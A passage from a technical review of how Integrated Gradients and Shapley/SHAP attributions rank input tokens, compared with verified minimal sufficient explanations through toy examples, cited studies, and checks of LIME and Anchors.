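Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. A close match doesn't show that the ranking is useful. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) reports that raising the number of steps from 50 to 250 for the language model BERT reduced the average error in the total from 0.304 to 0.055. But masking the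 top 20% of words lowered the model's confidence by about the same amount in both cases, 0.345 with 50 steps and 0.352 with 250.

### The two-input example

Integrated Gradients needs outputs for fractional inputs, which the two-input example from the first section does not define. The following formula matches all four rows of its table and fills in the values between them:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (1 − x₁)(2x₂ − 1/2)

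When x₁ = 1, the second term is 0 and the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. So {1} is still the only minimal explanation of f(1,1) = 1, even if both inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

The gradient is 3/2 − 2x₂ for input 1 and 2(1 − x₁) for input 2. On the line from the baseline (0,0) to (1,1), both inputs equal α, which averages 1/2. The scores are therefore 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 for input 1 and 2 × 1/2 = 1 for input 2. They add up to 1.5, which is f(1,1) − f(0,0), so completeness holds. But the top-1 set is {2}, which shares no inputs with the minimal explanation. With four steps, the sum above gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the total is a third too low, but the ranking is the same.

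Input 2 gets the higher score because the line approaches (1,1) diagonally. Input 1 is below 1 at every point before the end, so raising input 2 still raises the output. The sufficiency test fixes input 1 at 1, where input 2 has no effect. The line meets that condition only at its endpoint, and a single point adds nothing to an average. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses, and both matter here. The problem also extends beyond this formula. Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, and an impossibility theorem limits what any method with those two properties can reveal about a model.

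A path from baseline to input that moves input 1 from 0 to 1 before moving input 2 would give the right ranking, with scores of 1.5 and 0. The opposite order gives −0.5 and 2. If a minimal explanation fixes the output exactly, a path that moves its members first gives every other input a score of zero, because moving the others can no longer change the output. But building such a path requires already knowing the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

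The scores also depend on the formula's outputs at fractional inputs, which a model with binary inputs never receives. Replacing x₁ with √x₁ changes the formula's output only at fractional values of input 1, so the four rows of the table and the minimal explanation stay the same. But the scores become 5/6 for input 1 and 2/3 for input 2, so the top-1 set now contains the minimal explanation. Text has the same problem, because no sentence corresponds to a point halfway between a baseline and a word.

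### From a vector to one score per token

A token's embedding usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Integrated Gradients scores each number separately, so ranking tokens requires combining each token's scores into one. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to combine plain gradients: adding them up, taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and multiplying each by its corresponding embedding value before adding.

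If each token's vector had only two numbers, Integrated Gradients might score them 3 and −3 for "not" and 1 and 1 for "good". Ranking by signed sum puts "good" first, with 2 against 0, while ranking by norm puts "not" first, with about 4.2 against 1.4. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the norm with the mean, which ranks tokens in the same order as the sum because all embeddings in a model have the same number of entries.

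The signed sum preserves completeness, but large positive and negative effects can cancel to zero. The norm avoids cancellation but discards the sign, so a token that lowers the predicted label's score can rank as high as one that raises it. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) takes the absolute value of each token's signed sum, so effects can still cancel within a token, and the ranking doesn't depend on whether the token raises or lowers the score overall.

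Discarding the sign sometimes helps. In the two-input example, the plain gradient at (1,1) is −0.5 for input 1 and 0 for input 2. Ranking by signed value puts input 2 first, but ranking by absolute value correctly puts input 1 first. Input 1 guarantees the current output, even though lowering it would raise the output.

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) study a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They rank words by absolute score for their masking tests, but when they display a text, they set every score with the opposite sign to the overall rating to zero. If the tokenizer splits a word such as "unmotivated" into pieces, they add the pieces' scores together. They also add up the scores of grammatically linked words, because they found that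 in phrases like "not lazy" most of the score went to "not". Without that step, a short top-k set could contain "not" and leave out the word it negates, although a minimal explanation may need both.

There may be no convention that works best for every model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested many configurations of four popular methods on classifiers that had learned to rely on known words. Configurations that earlier work had dismissed sometimes found those words better than the recommended configurations did.

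### The choice of baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the baseline and the path are among the choices that determine an attribution but that users rarely see. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

These are the scores in the two-input example for several baselines:

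| Baseline | Input 1 | Input 2 | First by signed score | First by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | input 2 | input 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | input 2 | input 2 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | input 2 | input 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | tie | tie |

For a baseline (b₁, b₂), Integrated Gradients gives input 1 a score of (1 − b₁)(1/2 − b₂) and input 2 a score of (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂). The second score is larger by (1 − b₁)/2, so no baseline with values between 0 and 1 puts input 1 first by signed score. Ranking by absolute score puts input 1 first only if b₂ is above 3/4 and b₁ is below 1.

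In the last row, input 1 gets zero because it has the same value in the baseline as in the actual input. The formula multiplies by the difference between the two values, so any token left unchanged in the baseline gets zero, however much the model relies on it. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* leaves the prompt template and special tokens unchanged, and Aghababaei and colleagues do the same with the markers at the start and end of a text.

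Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for the remaining tokens. They admit that it matches no valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Enguehard prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a missing word. The padding token's embedding, by contrast, is untrained and may lie close to that of a meaningful word.

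The choice of baseline can make a large difference. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) used the padding token with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews from SST-2. Removing the top 20% of words lowered the model's confidence by 0.248. Enguehard reports a drop of 0.445 with the mask token as baseline. The two experiments appear comparable, because gradient times input, which has no baseline, scored 0.112 in both.

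Aghababaei and colleagues found the reverse on their agency model. They compared the zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines and chose zero. The differences were small, but the mask token was consistently the worst. The best baseline may therefore depend on the model and the task.

How well a baseline does may also depend on the test. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier by how fast the output fell when they replaced the top-ranked pixels. The ranking changed considerably with the replacement they used. For linear models, they proved that replacing pixels with zeros favours Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient. A baseline may therefore do well in a masking test partly because it resembles the test's replacement.

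*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. Models that generate text one token at a time have no trained equivalent. Training on masked text supplies masks and real words but no mixtures of the two, so the points between them on the path are unfamiliar to the model, although the paper describes the whole path as made up of states seen in training.

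### Flat stretches of the path

Averaging along a path prevents one flat spot from hiding an input, but long flat stretches can still distort the ranking. By completeness, the scores collected where the output doesn't change add up to zero, but individual scores can be large. For example, the term 5(x₁ − x₂) is zero everywhere on the line from (0,0) to (1,1), yet it adds 5 to input 1's score and subtracts 5 from input 2's.

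Integrated Gradients can also miss inputs that matter when the function is flat along the path. The function (x₁ − x₂)² is 0 when two binary inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. To guarantee the output at (1,1), we have to fix both inputs, so the minimal explanation is {1, 2}. But both gradients are zero along the diagonal, so both inputs score zero, and a third input with a tiny positive effect would outrank them.

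The measurements of this effect come from images. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) divided the path for the classifier Inception-v3 into an unsaturated and a saturated part and calculated scores for each. The two sets of scores had little in common, and the saturated part's scores looked much noisier. The full Integrated Gradients scores were closer to those from the saturated part. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise found better gradients where the output changes quickly, and proposed concentrating the calculation there.

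In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the straight line because it adds fine detail and noise to an image at the same rate as the main shapes. They split the difference between image and baseline into components and add the largest first. The resulting maps are cleaner, but they note that neither their path nor the straight line is guaranteed to be faithful to the model. A cleaner map may also be no closer to a minimal explanation, since the one for the handwritten "2" in the previous section included black background pixels.

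### Points that match no word

On text, nearly every point on Integrated Gradients' straight path lies away from any real word's embedding. Sanyal and Ren designed discretized Integrated Gradients, which bends the path so that it passes closer to real words. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229 with one version of the method, and the drop in the model's confidence after removing the highest-ranked 20% of words grew from 0.248 to 0.310.

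The shorter distance may not have caused the improvement. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the distance and one of the masking scores averaged only 0.32, ranging from −0.68 to 1.00. Each correlation uses only the three methods for which the paper reports distances, so even the highest is weak evidence. A version that picked the intermediate words at random from the entire vocabulary also achieved most of the gain on two datasets.

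The discretized version lost its advantage when Enguehard used the mask token as the baseline. For DistilBERT on SST-2, ordinary Integrated Gradients then produced a larger drop in confidence (0.445 versus 0.384). Unfamiliar points may still distort individual rankings, but these results suggest that the baseline matters more than how far the points are from the nearest word.

### Sequential paths and newer methods

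Researchers have mainly tested these variants by masking words, comparing the rankings with annotated tokens, or asking people which highlights look best. The main experiments for the text methods don't compare top-k sets with minimal explanations. Small examples can still show where some of the methods would succeed or fail.

Enguehard's sequential method addresses a different problem with the path. When all the words move away from the baseline together, the intermediate sentence may mean something quite different from the original. The sequential method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding and keeps the other words unchanged. It did better than ordinary Integrated Gradients in most of the masking tests, but it takes n times as long on a text of n words. On short posts, Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per text for the sequential method and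 0.45 for the ordinary one. They found an improvement only for texts of up to ten tokens, and on only one of two masking measures.

By completeness, a word's total score before normalization is F(x) minus the output with that word masked, so masking each word in turn would give the same ranking without computing gradients. In the two-input example with a baseline of zero, the scores are 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 for input 1 and 1 − 1 = 0 for input 2. Ranking by absolute score finds the minimal explanation, but ranking by signed score misses it because it puts input 2 first.

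Masking single words fails when separate sets of words are each enough for the prediction. The toy review from the first section has two minimal explanations, {boring} and {not, good}, so masking any one word leaves the label negative. If the model outputs 1 for negative and 0 for positive, the sequential method scores every word zero, and the ranking carries no information about either minimal explanation.

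Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities for models that generate text one token at a time. The score of a token is

M × (0.5 S + 0.5 I)

where M is the token's share of the information flowing through the attention layers to the predicted token, S measures the curvature of the output as the token's embedding changes, and I measures how much the model's predictions shift when the token is masked. The curvature term is meant to detect influence where the gradient is zero. In the saturated example, however, the curvature at x = 2 is zero too. As the formula defines it, S also leaves out the curvature between different tokens, which is the only kind in the two-input example. There, S would be zero for both inputs, and I would identify input 1 as the one that matters. In the toy review, I has the same weakness as the sequential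 method, since masking any single word changes nothing.

HETA did far better than Integrated Gradients in the paper's own tests. One test measured how much the output changes when inputs are disturbed according to their attribution scores. With the language model GPT-J on a task about long-range connections between words, HETA scored 10.3 and Integrated Gradients scored 1.87. A second test compared the attribution given to relevant and irrelevant passages, using annotations from two other language models. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, but the paper's definition of this measure doesn't allow a method with non-negative attributions, like HETA, to score above 1, so those figures are hard to interpret.

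*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) returns to the gradient at the actual input, which requires no baseline or path. It scores each token by the norm of the gradient of some property of the prediction, such as the predicted word's score or the model's overall confidence. In masking tests on six language models and two datasets, the two versions based on more than a single predicted word significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 cases. In the two-input example, the same approach would give scores of 0.5 and 0, ranking input 1 first. It would also give zero to the saturated function's only input, which is the failure that motivated Integrated Gradients.

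## How Shapley values and SHAP rank tokens

Integrated Gradients moves every input from the baseline to its actual value at the same time. A Shapley value is an input's average effect on the output when inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. A word can therefore get credit even if masking it alone changes nothing, because in some orders it is added before the words that could replace it.

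### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. It starts from a number w(S) for each set S of players, which is the amount those players can achieve without the others. The players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the change in w that its arrival causes. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all orders. With n players, this gives

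φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In every order, the changes add up to the difference between w for the full set and w for the empty set, so the Shapley values add up to it as well.

For the toy review "The plot was not good and the acting was boring", let w(S) be 1 if the classifier outputs "negative" when everything outside S is masked, and 0 otherwise. Adding "boring" changes the label unless "not" and "good" were both added before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so its score is 2/3. Adding "not" changes the label only if "good" has been added and "boring" has not, so "not" scores 1/6, as does "good" by symmetry. The other seven tokens score zero. The top-1 set is the minimal explanation {boring},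 and the top-3 set also contains {not, good}. Sequential Integrated Gradients gave every word in this review a score of zero.

SHAP replaces the players with input features and defines w as an expected output:

w(S) = E[ f(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S ]

The value of S is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary at random. Sufficiency requires the output to stay the same in every case, but an average can equal the original output even if none of the individual outputs do.

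The scores also depend on how the inputs vary together. Suppose two binary inputs are always equal, each is 1 with probability 0.5, and the model outputs input 1. For the input (1,1), learning that either input is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so both get a score of 0.25, although the model ignores input 2. If the inputs vary independently, input 1 gets 0.5 and input 2 gets 0. SHAP's software mostly treats inputs as independent, and so do the examples below.

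### Cancellation in the two-input example

The two-input example from the first section outputs −1/2 for (0,0), 3/2 for (0,1), and 1 whenever input 1 is 1. The only minimal explanation of f(1,1) = 1 is {1}. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with input 1 fixed, 5/4 with input 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. There are only two orders to average over:

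| Order | Change from input 1 | Change from input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, then input 2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Input 2, then input 1 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

Létoffé and colleagues use this example because the ranking is backwards. Input 1 guarantees the output but scores zero, while input 2 scores 0.25 even though it belongs to no minimal explanation.

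Fixing input 1 sets the output to exactly 1 in both orders. But the expected output beforehand is below 1 in one order and above 1 in the other, so the two changes cancel. A Shapley value measures how far an input moves the expected output, so it doesn't measure the variation that fixing the input removes.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that once the fixed inputs form a sufficient set, the output no longer varies, so fixing another input changes nothing. Every non-zero contribution therefore comes from fixing an input while the inputs already fixed are insufficient. Input 2, for example, gets its entire score from the order in which it is fixed before input 1.

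These scores match the Integrated Gradients scores with the baseline (0.5, 0.5). The two methods always agree if the inputs are independent, the model's formula is linear in each input separately, and the baseline is the average input. The formula from the previous section therefore also gives the SHAP scores for other distributions of independent inputs, if we replace each input's baseline value with its probability of being 1. Input 2 has the higher signed score unless input 1 is always 1, so the choice of equal probabilities does not cause the wrong ranking.

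### Approximations for text

A text of 50 tokens has more than a quadrillion subsets, so nobody can evaluate w for all of them. Text also has no simple distribution to draw replacement words from, so implementations usually replace the absent tokens with a mask or another fixed placeholder. They then use the model's output for that one altered text in place of the expected output. In the two-input example, using 0 as the placeholder gives inputs 1 and 2 scores of 0.5 and 1, so input 2 still ranks first.

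Kernel SHAP evaluates the model on a random sample of subsets. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens are present, and uses the coefficients as the scores. A subset of size s out of n tokens gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For ten tokens, a subset of one token gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. With these weights, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every subset. With a sample, they contain random error that shrinks as the sample grows. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used 500 sampled subsets and 100 background examples for small tables of data, which can mean 50,000 model evaluations for one explanation.

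Partition SHAP, the usual choice for text, needs far fewer evaluations. It arranges neighbouring tokens in a tree of groups and considers only the orders in which the members of a group arrive together. The scores it computes are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. They can differ from the Shapley values even when the calculation is exact. For the three-word review "not good, boring", the toy classifier gives these scores:

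| Token | Shapley value | Partition, grouping "not" with "good" | Partition, grouping "good" with "boring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| not | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| good | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With the second grouping, "not" is always added before both "good" and "boring", when "good" is still missing, or after both, when "boring" has already made the label negative. Adding it never changes the label, so "not" scores zero even though it belongs to a minimal explanation.

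Gradient SHAP is closer to Integrated Gradients. It draws a baseline from a set of reference inputs and picks a random point on the line between the baseline and the actual input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline, then averages over many draws. On text it works with embeddings, so it needs one of the conventions from the previous section for combining each token's numbers into one score. With the four binary inputs as references, it gives the correct Shapley values of 0 and 0.25 in the two-input example. If we replace x₁ with √x₁ in the formula, Gradient SHAP's scores become 1/12 and 1/6. The Shapley values stay the same because they depend only on the outputs at the four binary inputs, so more sampling would not remove the difference.

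The SHAP software can misrank tokens because it samples too few subsets or because it computes a related quantity instead of the Shapley values. On circuits with at most ten features, Huang and Marques-Silva found that SHAP's ranking matched the ranking by exact Shapley values for only 3.5% of inputs. But better approximation would not help in the two-input example, because the exact values themselves are misleading. The evidence in the next part also concerns exact values.

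### How often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

To see how often Shapley values conflict with relevance, which means belonging to at least one minimal explanation, Huang and Marques-Silva went through all 65,536 functions with four binary inputs and a binary output. They calculated exact Shapley values and all the relevant features for each of the 16 inputs to each function, with all inputs equally likely. These are the shares of functions that showed each conflict for at least one input:

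| Conflict | Functions affected |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score while a relevant one has zero | 3.96% |

The conflict in the first row is harmless if the irrelevant feature still ranks last. The conflict in the second row changes the ranking, but it is less common than 61.72% suggests, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 cases is bad. Of the 1,048,576 individual predictions, 105,184 (about 10%) had such a reversal. At most 4% had a relevant feature with a score of zero.

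Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so the tests also included circuits built from decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets. The share of predictions with a reversal ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. On one dataset with nine features, at least two of the top three features were irrelevant for 25.8% of the inputs.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined decision trees published by other people. They found reversals for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a medical tree (20%) and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe (17%). For five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These models are small enough to analyse completely, and none of them is a neural network or processes text.

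Exhaustive search is impossible for larger functions, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, used proofs to construct examples. For any number of inputs from four up, they show how to build a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. The problem therefore does not disappear in larger models, but the proofs don't establish how common it is. The proven lower bound on the number of functions with a reversal is only 1 for four inputs, whereas exhaustive search found 40,448.

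Shapley values can also misrank inputs when the model's output has no sudden jumps. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two real-valued inputs in which input 1 alone guarantees the prediction but scores 0, while input 2 scores 1/2. They then give a continuous model with the same scores, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs.

### Evidence for and against the prediction

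A reversal does not always mean that the top-k set misses a minimal explanation. In one constructed example, a function outputs 1 if input 4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three inputs are 1. When all four inputs are 1, it outputs 0, and the only minimal explanation for that output is {1, 2, 3}. Each of these three inputs scores −0.12 and input 4 scores 0.17, so input 4, which is irrelevant, ranks first by absolute value.

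However, the scores measure how much each input moves the output towards 1, and the prediction here is 0. Input 4 makes an output of 1 more likely, so it is evidence against the prediction. Ranking the inputs by how much they support the predicted class gives the first three a score of 0.12 each and input 4 a score of −0.17, so the top three are exactly the minimal explanation.

The medical tree has a similar case. For one patient, the minimal explanations are {age, vomiting} and {age, zone}. Zone is whether the patient lives in a rural, peri-urban or urban area. Age scores 0.3572, vomiting and zone score 0.0449 each, and the patient's lack of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) scores −0.1428. The top two features by absolute value are age and petechiae, which together are not sufficient. The top two by signed score are age and either vomiting or zone, and both pairs are minimal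 explanations.

Using the sign does not remove every reversal. For another patient and the same prediction, zone is relevant but scores exactly 0, while gender is irrelevant and scores 0.0004. This reversal does not affect coverage, because the top-ranked feature, the presence of petechiae, guarantees the prediction by itself. The two-input example fails under both conventions. So does the film review from the first section in which "nice" outranks "very", even though {very, good} is the minimal explanation. All three scores are positive, so using the sign does not change their ranking.

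Huang and Marques-Silva compare only absolute values when they count reversals. The reversal rates might be higher or lower for users who rank by signed score, which is more natural when looking for the tokens that produced a prediction.

### Shared credit among redundant tokens

Long texts often repeat the same evidence. If several words each provide the same evidence, the Shapley value divides the credit equally among them, so each may get a low score even though any one of them would be enough for the prediction.

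Consider a model that adds 0.6 to a review's negative score if it contains at least one of the words "boring", "dull" and "tedious", and adds 0.3 if it contains "slow". It labels the review negative if the total is above 0.5. If masking words is the only allowed change, a review with all four words has three minimal explanations, {boring}, {dull} and {tedious}. "Slow" is irrelevant because it is not sufficient alone, and any set that includes one of the other words is sufficient without it. But "slow" has the highest Shapley value for the negative score, 0.3, compared with 0.2 for each of the three interchangeable words. The top-1 set is therefore {slow}, which does not guarantee the label.

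Raising k to 2 fixes this case, but other cases need a larger k. Suppose a long review contains 15 interchangeable words that score 0.04 each and nine minor words that add 0.05 each. Together the minor words contribute 0.45, which is below the threshold, so all nine are irrelevant. But they rank first, so the top nine words contain no minimal explanation, even though every minimal explanation is a single word.

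This failure depends on which output the user explains. If we explain the label, coded as 1 for negative and 0 for positive, instead of the model's numerical score, "slow" and all the minor words get zero. The interchangeable words share all the credit and rank first. Explaining the label can still produce misleading rankings, as the search over functions with binary outputs shows, but it gives no credit to tokens that only make the model more confident in a label that other tokens already guarantee.

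In the medical tree, vomiting and zone also share credit, because either can complete the explanation together with age. Sharing is not the only reason they rank below petechiae, since even their combined score of 0.0898 is smaller than petechiae's 0.1428.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for some questions, no way of interpreting the scores is reliable. Counterexamples alone can't show this, because a better interpretation might avoid these errors. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means the same as for Integrated Gradients, except that an average output over many background inputs may replace the output at the baseline. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input's score depends only on its own function.

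The theorem concerns how the output responds when one input moves a limited distance from its actual value. A user might want to know whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The user sees the attribution scores and applies any rule to choose between two possible behaviours. We can judge the rule by its specificity, the probability of recognizing the first behaviour when it is present, and its sensitivity, the same probability for the second. Both are worst-case figures over all models with the behaviour in question. The theorem states that

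specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5, already reaches this limit.

The first assumption is that the baseline, or at least some of the background data, lies outside the range in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

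A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input's actual value is 1 and its baseline is 0, so completeness requires its score to be f(1) − f(0). One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, and keeps rising beyond it. Another model's output also starts at 0, but rises to 1.2 when the input is 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at the actual value. The input gets a score of 1 in both models, but increasing it slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. In general, any behaviour near the actual value can occur with any score, because we can change the function farther away without affecting it there.

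A construction similar to one by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to minimal explanations, which they do not discuss, when the allowed changes are small. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two functions, one for each input, and both inputs have a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first function slopes upwards around 1 but has the same value at 1 as at 0. The second is flat around 1, where its value is 1 higher than at 0. Any complete and linear method gives input 1 a score of 0 and input 2 a score of 1, so the top-1 set is {2}. But if each input can move by only 0.1, only input 1 can change the output, and the only minimal explanation is {1}.

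This conflict arises partly because the scores cover the whole distance to the baseline, while the minimal explanation covers only a small region. If both inputs could move all the way to 0, input 2 would also matter, and the minimal explanation would be {1, 2}. But in the two-input example, the scores and the sufficiency test use the same four inputs and still disagree.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the methods often work poorly on typical models too. They prove that for a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether scores could identify the direction or size of local effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close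 to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. None of the experiments used text.

Despite this result, the scores do identify the effects of the inputs for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Knowing more about the model or its training data might also rule out the troublesome alternatives. Another option is to query the model directly instead of using the scores. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too quickly, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. But the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

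### Which defences survive

The main defence of Shapley values is that they measure an input's average contribution rather than identify the minimal inputs a model relies on. In the two-input example, fixing input 2 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4 when input 1 is free. The calculation breaks none of Shapley's rules. One rule requires a score of zero for an input that never changes w, whichever set it joins, but input 2 does change w.

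Huang and Marques-Silva reply that irrelevant features don't help to change a prediction or to keep it. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, they prove that if changing a set of features can flip a prediction and the set includes an irrelevant feature, then changing a smaller set without that feature can also flip it. In the two-input example, changing input 1 is both necessary and sufficient to change the output, so changing only input 2, the top-ranked input, won't change it.

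This reply succeeds against anyone who uses the ranking to find which features guarantee or flip a prediction, but it doesn't show that average contribution is useless. Létoffé and colleagues go further and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that used SHAP. That seems too broad, since a study concerned only with average effects could be correct even if its top-ranked features don't guarantee any prediction.

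A second defence is that critics built the counterexamples on purpose. This is true of the two-input example and the continuous models, but not of the published decision trees, where about one prediction in five or six had a reversal. A stronger objection is to applying those rates to language models. All the counts come from one research group, the largest models had ten features, and the calculations treated every combination of inputs as equally likely. Words chosen independently don't form realistic sentences, so the rates for text could be quite different.

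Some examples also treat class labels as numbers, and here the defence is right. Huang and Marques-Silva consider a classifier with three classes and two binary inputs. It outputs class A whenever input 1 is 1, class B for (0,1) and class C for (0,0). For the input (1,1), the only minimal explanation is {1}. The scores depend on the numbers that stand for the classes:

| Numbers for A, B and C | Input 1 | Input 2 |
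|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4, 3, 0 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The paper uses the numbers in the first row and gets a misleading ranking. Swapping the numbers for A and B corrects the ranking, although the classifier still makes the same decisions. The last row follows the usual practice of explaining the predicted class's own score, and it gives the irrelevant input zero. The objection therefore considerably weakens the multi-class examples and the results for one decision diagram with four classes. It does not affect models with two classes, where 0 and 1 indicate whether the model chose a given class, or models whose output is a real quantity, such as the two-input example.

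The critics do not reject Shapley's rule for dividing credit. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) attributes the problem to the function w that SHAP uses. A corrected version sets w(S) to 1 if the set of inputs S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, input 1 then scores 1 and input 2 scores 0, because w no longer credits a set for raising the average output.

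## How often top-ranked sets contain a verified explanation

The examples so far show that a top-k set from Integrated Gradients or SHAP can miss a minimal explanation, but not how often this happens with trained models. To measure this for text, researchers would have to rank the tokens in many texts, compute a verified minimal explanation for each text, and count how often the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens contain the whole explanation. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies use tabular data instead of text, test other explanation methods, compare rankings instead of sets, or use a masking test instead of a verifier.

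Some of these results still give a coverage rate. Every sufficient set contains a minimal explanation, so the share of top-k sets that are sufficient is also the share that contain at least one minimal explanation. The share that contain one particular explanation for each input can't be higher, but it can be much lower.

### Exact checks of LIME and Anchors

The earliest of these measurements used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) trained boosted trees on five tabular datasets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending, with 9 to 21 features each. They translated each model into logical and arithmetic constraints so a solver could search all possible inputs for one that has the same values for the explanation's features but gets a different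 prediction. If the solver found none, the explanation was sufficient, and they checked whether it would stay sufficient with any feature removed.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested Anchors and LIME on 15,467 distinct inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around an input and uses that model's coefficients as attribution scores. LIME requires a set number of features to return, so they used the size of a minimal explanation they had already found for the same input. In effect, they tested a top-k set with the smallest k that could cover that explanation.

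| Dataset | LIME: insufficient | LIME: sufficient but reducible | LIME: minimal | Anchors: insufficient | Anchors: sufficient but reducible | Anchors: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
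| German | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Adding LIME's two sufficient categories gives the share of its sets that contained some minimal explanation: 76.0% on Lending, 38.7% on Adult, 28.1% on COMPAS, 14.7% on German and 5.9% on Recidivism. Fewer sets contained the specific explanation whose size LIME was given. LIME's set had the same number of features as that explanation, so it could contain the explanation only by being identical to it, and it would then be counted in the "minimal" column. The rate was therefore at most 75.6% on Lending and 0.1% on German. Slightly larger sets would have been more likely to contain the explanation, but the experiment did not include any.

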